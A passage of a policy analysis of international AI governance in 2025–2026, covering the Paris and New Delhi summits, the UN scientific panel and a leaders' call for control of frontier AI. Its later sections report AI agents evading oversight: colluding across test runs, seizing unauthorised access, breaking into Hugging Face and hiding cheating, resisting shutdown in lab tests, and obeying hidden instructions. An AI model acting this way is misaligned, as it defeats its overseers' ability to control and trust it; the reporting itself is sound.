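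Von der Leyen also announced that the EU's InvestAI programme had reached €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", or very large computing centres for AI (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the European Commission was adding the other €50 billion.

Macron declared "We're in the race" at the Paris summit, although governments had started the summits partly because they feared a race. One reason for his position, which the two-state example leaves out, is that a country without strong AI companies has little influence over how others build AI. Europe had few such companies. But a government that has just raised billions to catch up will find it harder to accept a slower pace.

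France also promoted public-interest AI, meaning systems built for public benefit rather than mainly for profit. Current AI, a new partnership of public and private organisations, was to support large projects of this kind. Analysts hoped the partnership would offset the dominance of private companies, but it was unclear whether the United States would help.

Macron said of regulation, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But when he described a European model of AI, he talked about protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, whereas the European Commission had based its policy since 2020 on fundamental rights, safety and trust.

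Discussion of severe risks continued mostly at some of the summit's roughly 100 side events, held over ten days. Bengio, whose first full Safety Report had just come out, attended many of them. China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although it works differently from the British and American institutes.

### The Paris statement

The leaders' statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI has six priorities: widening access to AI, making it open and trustworthy, encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration, improving AI's effects on work, making it environmentally sustainable, and coordinating its governance. The signatories planned a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study what AI does to jobs. They also agreed to do more about AI's environmental impact, though without substantial commitments.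 According to the BBC, they noted that energy use had come up at an AI summit for the first time.

The signatories include "safe" among seven adjectives for the AI they want, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But none of the six priorities concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The priorities also leave out risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them ready by then.

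The BBC counted 60 signatory countries, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, which Adamson and Madhani called a surprise. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said in Paris that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI. The United States and Britain did not sign.

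### Two refusals

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit agreement, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS cites reports that officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* also mentions American unease about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

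Britain's official objection was almost the reverse. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation five months later in reply to a question from the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

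Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the British government disagreed with. The fact-checking group Full Fact said the refusal to sign put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk, but UKAI, a trade body, hoped the decision would make it easier to work with American partners.

Downing Street denied that Britain had followed the United States and said it did not know why the Americans had not signed. But the day before, while his officials were still negotiating, technology minister Peter Kyle had called the United States an "unignorable force". Britain may have both found the text weak and not wanted to sign it without the Americans. Its later conduct in New Delhi makes the official explanation harder to accept as the only reason.

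### Vance's case for opportunity

In a speech on 11 February, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces his four main points. The administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the first choice of foreign partners, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias, and make sure it created jobs for American workers.

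Vance argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a technology with great promise for medicine, employment and national security, and would unfairly benefit established companies. He objected to European rules on online content and data protection, which he thought burdened American firms. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted countries to build power plants and chip factories instead.

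According to DW, he also warned them against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying it would give a foreign government access to their information infrastructure. Weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model that alarmed investors in American AI.

The argument that regulation favors established companies is a good one against rules that apply to every business, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more customers. It is much weaker against the Seoul commitments, which concern frontier models that only a few companies can afford to train.

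Vance spoke mainly about the drawbacks of caution, though he did say that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. In the terms of the two-state example, he said much more about the value of a lead than about the harm from racing.

He left before von der Leyen spoke. She defended the need for safe AI but also promised to cut red tape, so the two governments agreed more about the summit's new direction than his departure suggested.

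### What became of the companies' reports

The Paris summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Many had published one by then, but CSIS found that no company presented its framework at the event. Companies talked about innovation and showed new products instead.

Some companies reported their progress elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, said in a statement for the summit that since Seoul it had published system cards (detailed reports on new models) and that it would update its safety framework later in the year. Outsiders compared what companies had promised with what they had done. One of them, The Midas Project, announced its findings eight days after the summit ended and said governments should make sure that companies do not profit from the reputation such promises bring unless they keep them.

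Only a summit brought together the companies' leaders and the governments they had made promises to. A minister could have asked Mistral, for example, why it had no framework when France's president was hosting. Without such questions, a company that missed the deadline faced little more than criticism from campaigners.

### New Delhi and its seven pillars

India's summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, about two weeks after Bengio's second full report came out. At least 20 heads of state and government attended. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) cites participants who said the event was open to far more people than earlier summits but drew fewer senior policymakers.

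On 21 February, the Indian government announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists them as 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the official total to 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An undated list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

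The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, each with at least one initiative attached.

| Pillar | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
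| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers; a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long. The governments do not promise to join or pay for any of the initiatives, and in most cases they only "take note" of them, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging that something exists. The declaration contains no budget or deadline for the initiatives.

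The passage on secure and trusted AI is the one relevant to safety. In it, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also note that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better, but do not say what those aspects are. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, privacy or human rights.

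The Trusted AI Commons could still be useful, since a country without a testing institute might find tools there that it could not develop itself. Its value will depend on whether countries with good tests contribute them, and they may hesitate to share tests for dangerous abilities.

The summit also produced two voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", whose name recalls the safety commitments made in Seoul. One is about data on how people use AI. The other is for organisations and governments to work on tests of how well AI performs in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the aim of this second commitment as ensuring that systems are effective for diverse populations. Better tests in languages such as Telugu could also help the institutes, whose automated graders had been unreliable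 in those languages, but the commitment does not deal with severe risks.

### Why the United States and China could both endorse it

New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley Park at which the United States and China endorsed the same declaration, but the American position on international rules had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. He also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy.

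Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented his position as continuing Vance's attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explains his alternative, in which countries would secure their "AI sovereignty" with the help of American technology.

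The declaration's wording made these positions easy to combine. Governments promise to respect national sovereignty, and the text does not use the word "governance". It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", which had reportedly bothered American officials in Paris. It has a pillar on energy, but this is about making AI more efficient.

China had its own reasons to like the New Delhi text. In Paris, its representatives had complained about Western limits on access to AI and promoted open-source models, and the New Delhi endorsers agreed that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate". But China's endorsement is weak evidence of commitment. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) includes one participant's account that there was almost no Chinese participation because the meeting coincided with Chinese New Year.

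Britain endorsed the declaration too, although the reasons ministers gave for refusing the Paris statement also applied to this one. Those may not have been their only reasons. One obvious difference is that the United States supported this declaration but not the Paris statement, though Britain may also have decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing.

### The four texts compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
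|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; not China | 60 to 64, depending on the count; China but not the US or UK | 88 on 21 February, 91 on 24 February, including the US and China |
| **Main risks named** | Misuse and loss of control, with possible "catastrophic" harm; also bias, privacy and deceptive content | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on work and the environment | Unspecified "security aspects"; demand for energy and natural resources |
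| **What governments undertook** | Build shared evidence; make national policies based on risk | Promote outside evaluations; work to identify thresholds for severe risk | Support public-interest AI; study effects on jobs | Very little beyond noting voluntary initiatives |
| **Follow-up** | Research network; meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit; network of institutes | Jobs observatories; a public-interest AI platform | "Continued cooperation", with no date or task |

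### Did the new agenda help or hurt?

Defenders of the change say it gave the summits legitimacy. Most governments had no part in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and many worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining models they don't have. India's state broadcaster, News On AIR, described the endorsements as a "broad-based global consensus" in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). R Street Institute's *Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* argues instead that the earlier summits were too pessimistic and that overregulation in Europe would leave room for authoritarian states to dominate the market.

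Critics say that the summits lost their purpose. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because the Paris meeting had produced so little.

The lists of endorsing countries support the claim about membership. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi one. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley countries missing from the Indian ministry's list, which includes both Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. The breadth is impressive, but governments that agree on so little else could endorse the text partly because it required almost nothing of them.

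The development agenda looks weaker on paper than its defenders suggest. The New Delhi Declaration does not promise countries computing power, trained staff or a say in how developers test their models. The Paris statement offers somewhat more, but the large sums announced at that summit were for France and the EU. People who had wanted earlier summits to deal with present harms did not get what they asked for either. The Bletchley signatories had at least listed discrimination and privacy, but by New Delhi these had disappeared along with the catastrophic risks.

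The summit texts largely support the critics on safety. In Seoul, ministers described particular dangers and set themselves a task with a deadline. By New Delhi, they no longer named the dangers. The loss was limited, because the earlier texts didn't oblige anyone to act either, and work on the Safety Report and joint testing continued outside the summits. But there was no longer a regular occasion on which leaders might have had to answer for unfinished work.

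It is less clear that wider membership caused the shift to adoption. In 2023, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria all accepted the warning about catastrophic harm. In Seoul, ministers combined their passages on severe risk with support for developing countries, training for workers and energy-efficient chips, so they could pursue development without leaving safety out. The turn in Paris came from the French hosts, who wanted investment, and from a new American administration hostile to international regulation. Both countries had been involved since Bletchley Park.

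After January 2025, a small summit would probably also have struggled to get the United States to sign a strong safety text. But the governments that wanted one could have reached their own agreement alongside the general declaration, as the parties to the testing understanding had done at Bletchley Park.

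## The United Nations: a scientific panel and a dialogue of governments

The host of each summit chose the guests, and only ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has a vote, including those without AI companies. This makes the UN attractive to countries that other forums leave out, but it also makes demanding agreements hard to reach. UN members have created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a linked yearly meeting where governments discuss it.

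### From an advisory body to a resolution

UN secretary-general António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, the same day Sunak proposed his own expert panel in London. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD Principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The advisers recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help poorer countries. They also considered an agency with powers to monitor states and enforce rules, but thought it too early to propose one.

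Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. They then negotiated the rules for both in New York over several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records consultations with member states in January and February 2025. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August.

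Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI. The June draft (UN, 2025) described the Compact as covering "the non-military domain". By 17 July, the draft (UN, 2025) also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain, and negotiators kept this wording. This matters for the two-state example because part of the value of a lead in AI is military, so the UN Panel can study the harm that racing does but only some of the reasons why states race.

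### The Panel's rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules. It passed without a vote, according to the Assembly's record. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general publishes an open call and proposes a list of names, and the Assembly appoints the members. In proposing names, the secretary-general must consider expertise, range of disciplines, region, gender and countries' levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

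Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't bar people with such interests or require the UN to publish the disclosures, though it does require donations to the Panel to be public. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Her knowledge is useful to a panel that assesses frontier AI, but readers could better judge the Panel's findings if they could see every member's disclosures.

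The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects when it thinks they are needed. Its co-chairs also answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel has no power to inspect companies, demand data or recommend a particular law.

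### A vote on the members

The Global Dialogue formally launched on 25 September 2025. Guterres had issued the call for candidates for the Panel by the time IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reported the launch. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people he had recommended. This time it held a vote, with 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

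The Panel cannot dictate anything, so the objection is misplaced if taken literally. But a government that opposes global rules has some reason to be wary of the science as well, because an accepted account of the dangers would strengthen the case for rules, as people who want an "IPCC for AI" hope.

Despite the American vote, the Panel has two members from the United States. China and Germany also have two each, and no other country has more than one. Eight members come from African countries. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

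### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, then met in person in Madrid in April. It published its preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report has a chapter of findings on each of seven domains.

| Domain | One finding from the report |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
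| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
| Economy | Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions made popular coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
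| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries were victims of sexualised deepfakes |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

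The Panel treats the benefits as real but repeats that access to AI does not guarantee them. Its best evidence is a 2025 randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and students whose AI tutor gave only hints and guided steps did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the group with the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutor's design reduced this harm for the students who used it. Governments that endorsed wider access in New Delhi might therefore want to consider how the AI tools in their schools are designed.

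The report also shows that only a few countries and companies would have to change course for restraint to work. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. In the chapter on security, the Panel writes that coordinated international action on shared standards could reduce risks by preventing a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. This race is the problem in the two-state example. The Panel includes two Americans and two Chinese. Its members speak only for themselves, but they could publish this statement without governments negotiating it first.

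#### Loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's central concern is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel is especially concerned about AI agents, arguing that giving them more freedom to act increases the risk of losing control of them and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. Testers have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

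Another concern is that AI increasingly helps to build AI. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. If this speeds up AI progress, people will have less time to learn how to control each new generation of systems, and the systems may eventually outsmart them.

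The Panel finds that nobody has yet turned "human oversight", the usual solution, into a measurable requirement. Having a person check the output at the end, or even at every step, does not automatically improve results. The Panel would rather assign people to uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that software cannot yet check.

The Panel does not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is. It has fairly direct evidence that models sometimes disobey, but its argument that this could lead to a catastrophe relies on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. A government trying to estimate *h*, the harm from racing, would learn from the report that the harm could be very large and that existing methods cannot rule this out.

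#### Countries that cannot test a model

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Even governments with experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share.

The Panel distinguishes access to AI from influence over it. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may have plenty of access but little control over the safeguards or whether they suit local conditions. A fraud in East Africa, for example, might involve mobile payments and a local language that the developer never tested. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, which is consistent with some of the testing institutes' findings.

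The report's possible remedies include national or regional safety institutes, technical experts on loan to regulators, and coalitions that pool money, computing power and staff. Regional institutes look the most realistic for small countries. A country with few specialists could share the cost of testing in a common language, though it would still need developers to give it access to closed models.

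The Panel also repeats the UN trade and development agency's figure of 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance, which originates in the advisory body's 2024 count. The figure is probably too high now because many governments have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although endorsing a two-page text does not give a country a team to test AI systems.

#### How far the members agreed

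The resolution contains no voting rule for the Panel's reports. According to the disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. The report doesn't identify who disagreed, or about what. Unlike the IPCC's reports, it doesn't give a level of confidence for each finding, but it lists subjects on which the Panel cannot draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

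The report shows some signs of haste. In the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945, but the economy chapter gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The report also draws on companies' accounts of their own models but, unlike the Safety Report, does not mark them. These are modest faults in a first report written in four months, but they would matter more if governments based rules on particular figures.

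The members also come close to the limit on giving advice when they write that AI agents are "a step change that demands action" and that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. Guterres, who was not bound by that limit, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

### The first brief: agents that escaped a test

The Panel had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, instead dealt with an event that OpenAI had disclosed only in July. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

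The dpa-AFX article *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports, citing the brief, that about 1,200 agents in separate test runs exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents should not have been able to coordinate, but they found a way to communicate through an internal software tool built for something else. They also gained internet access and administrator rights without authorisation, and hid their attempts to cheat the test.

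The Panel's explanation distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable. A misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, so improving its planning can worsen its behaviour by making it better at reaching that goal. In the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel treats the incident as misalignment. OpenAI had not told its agents to cheat, and breaking out of the test environment was a step towards cheating.

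The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to the press release, all three have now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about it is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

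The brief came out on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. This was fast enough to be useful, and much faster than a yearly report. The Panel managed this partly by publishing an "advance unedited version", and neither the UN nor any government had to approve the findings.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. Dignum had served on the Secretary-General's advisory body. The three questioned the Panel's choice of incident, its framing and its proposed solutions, and found the Panel itself opaque. They argued that the brief emphasized abstract risks of losing control and neglected corporate liability, a well-tested way of making companies take care.

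This is only partly fair. The Panel listed failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response, all of which were OpenAI's responsibility. In the press release it called neglected basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But it described the way developers train agents as the more serious concern. The press release recommends learning from incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in other industries, and does not mention liability.

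The two explanations are also compatible. If loss of control needs all three of Bengio's conditions, a company can prevent it by removing any one, and the environment is the easiest to change. Liability would give it a reason to do so. The Panel's deeper worry is that this remedy may stop working once agents can find gaps in any environment. The incident is evidence that they can exploit a badly secured environment, but weaker evidence that they can exploit a well-secured one.

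Members of the Panel seem to differ more in tone than in substance. On the day they published a warning that the traditional model of safeguards was "unravelling", Barral told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa criticised the debate for treating AI as something that will either kill everyone or hardly matter. Bengio asked for a rational discussion that separates what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Two days later he attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, a subject outside the mandate of the Panel he co-chairs.

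### The Global Dialogue

The preliminary report was written for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first annual session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report was published. The session took place alongside AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. More than 30 members of the Panel were due to attend, according to a UN press release.

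Under the resolution, each session lasts at most two days. It includes a plenary open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society; a segment for ministers and other senior officials; a presentation of the Panel's report; and discussions on particular themes. Sessions alternate between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics.

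Seven subjects are on the permanent agenda:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical effects
- compatibility between national approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The list includes safety and oversight for governments worried about frontier risk, and capacity and open models for those that want more AI. But the Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, so safety has to compete for time in a two-day meeting. A discussion of open models could at least bring the two agendas together. According to the Panel's report, these models let countries keep sensitive data at home and adapt AI to local needs, but their developers lose nearly all ability to prevent misuse.

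The United States had publicly opposed global governance of AI before the Geneva session, and Kratsios had restated that opposition in New Delhi a week after the vote on the Panel's members. The Panel's co-chairs, by contrast, presented their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, as Mila reported. These positions can coexist at the Dialogue because the session does not require governments to resolve their disagreement.

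The formal outcome is a summary written by the co-chairs. They can record disagreement without delaying the text, but it commits no government to anything. The summary is weaker than even the New Delhi Declaration, which governments had to endorse. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have a harder task. They are to hold consultations among governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

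### Three ways to assess evidence for governments

The UN Panel combines features of the IPCC and the Safety Report, though governments exert their influence at different points in each.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Countries at the Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme, 1988 |
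| **Selection** | Secretary-general proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them for three years | The Chair chooses the writers; 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers | Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate authors; the Bureau chooses |
| **Approval** | Broad consensus of the members; no government or UN approval | The Chair decides | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters |
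| **Scope** | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI; emerging risks since 2026 | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and ways to limit warming |
| **Frequency** | Yearly, with briefs when needed | About once a year, with updates in 2025 | Full assessments every five to seven years |

Governments' influence on the UN Panel is greatest over who its members are and whether it continues. They cannot edit or veto its reports, but a government that dislikes a finding can apply pressure later. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end. The UN must also support the Panel "within existing resources" and through voluntary donations.

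Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy is fragile. He argues that governments need assessments that fit political reality, while scientists need freedom from political influence. The Panel has that freedom, and its legitimacy comes from how it was appointed, a broader basis than the Safety Report has. However, no government has agreed to the Panel's conclusions, whereas governments do agree to IPCC summaries.

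### Duplication, and one scientist in two chairs

By the summer of 2026, governments had received two reports on AI within five months. Both describe the evidence dilemma and models that can recognise a test. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's preliminary report broadly fits the division of labour he has suggested, since much of it covers wider effects on schools, jobs, languages and children. Its first thematic brief does not, because it covers loss of control, one of the Safety Report's main subjects.

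Some duplication is useful. The Safety Report depends heavily on British staff, while the UN Panel depends heavily on the General Assembly, so either could survive if the other lost its support. Countries that had no part in the Safety Report may trust the UN Panel because they helped to appoint its members. And if the two groups of experts separately reached the same conclusion, governments would have more reason to believe it.

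The UN Panel and the group behind the 2026 Safety Report are not separate enough for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Bengio is involved in both, and the Panel cites the report as evidence for several claims, including the evidence dilemma and the reliance of safety tests on developers' goodwill. When the Panel repeats one of these points, an official learns that Bengio's fellow members were broadly willing to accept it, which is worth something, but doesn't gain a second body of evidence.

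The Safety Report's rules give Bengio the final say over what he and his colleagues write, whereas on the UN Panel he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa. His double role helps the two groups avoid needless repetition and share new findings quickly. It also makes both groups' reports easier to dismiss, because he is well known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, and a government that distrusts his judgement can raise the same objection to each. Appointing a different chair for one of the groups would weaken that objection, as would publishing an account of where the Panel's members disagree.

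The UN panel and the Safety Report could eventually merge. The Safety Report still needs a long-term host, and the UN is an obvious candidate. A merger would save scarce experts from reviewing the same literature twice and would give poorer countries a formal part in the work. But the merged report would be exposed to votes in the General Assembly and might have to exclude military uses. In 2025, losing American backing might have been another drawback, but the Safety Report has since lost that backing anyway.

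## September to November 2026: leaders call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack and 22 political leaders issued a joint call for control of frontier AI. The attack was one of several recent incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. By 25 September, it had also paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. Earlier warnings about loss of control had relied mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts, but these incidents affected organisations outside the laboratory.

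Heads of government met executives of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, before any of this became public. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the Paris meeting in November as a continuation of those contacts. The summer's incidents therefore seem to have sped up an effort already under way.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

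Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other names come from 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain
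- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, South Africa
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Singapore
- **Americas:** Canada

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The extra country may be a late addition, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India are not on the Finnish list. Half of the 20 countries are not on the list of Bletchley signatories, although some, such as Denmark, belong to the EU, which is on it.

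The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed the safeguards on tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want AI to remain under human control, without widening the gap between countries in access to its benefits. They make three requests, addressed to companies, governments and UN members.

The Call says companies should adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. At Bletchley Park, governments had said only that developers had a strong responsibility to test their models. The request for access is sensible, because government testers still depend on what developers choose to show them. But a company can drop a rule it makes for itself, as several did with their pledges to pause, so only a law can make testing mandatory. The leaders who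 signed the Call are among the few people in a position to propose such a law, but they did not ask governments for one.

They asked governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. That access would help institutes with few resources, such as Kenya's. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A later section examines this proposal.

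UN secretary-general António Guterres welcomed the Call. The Hindustan Times notes that the Call does not bind anyone, define the thresholds or create an agency. The signatories do not promise to do anything themselves, and no company signed.

### The Security Council meets on AI

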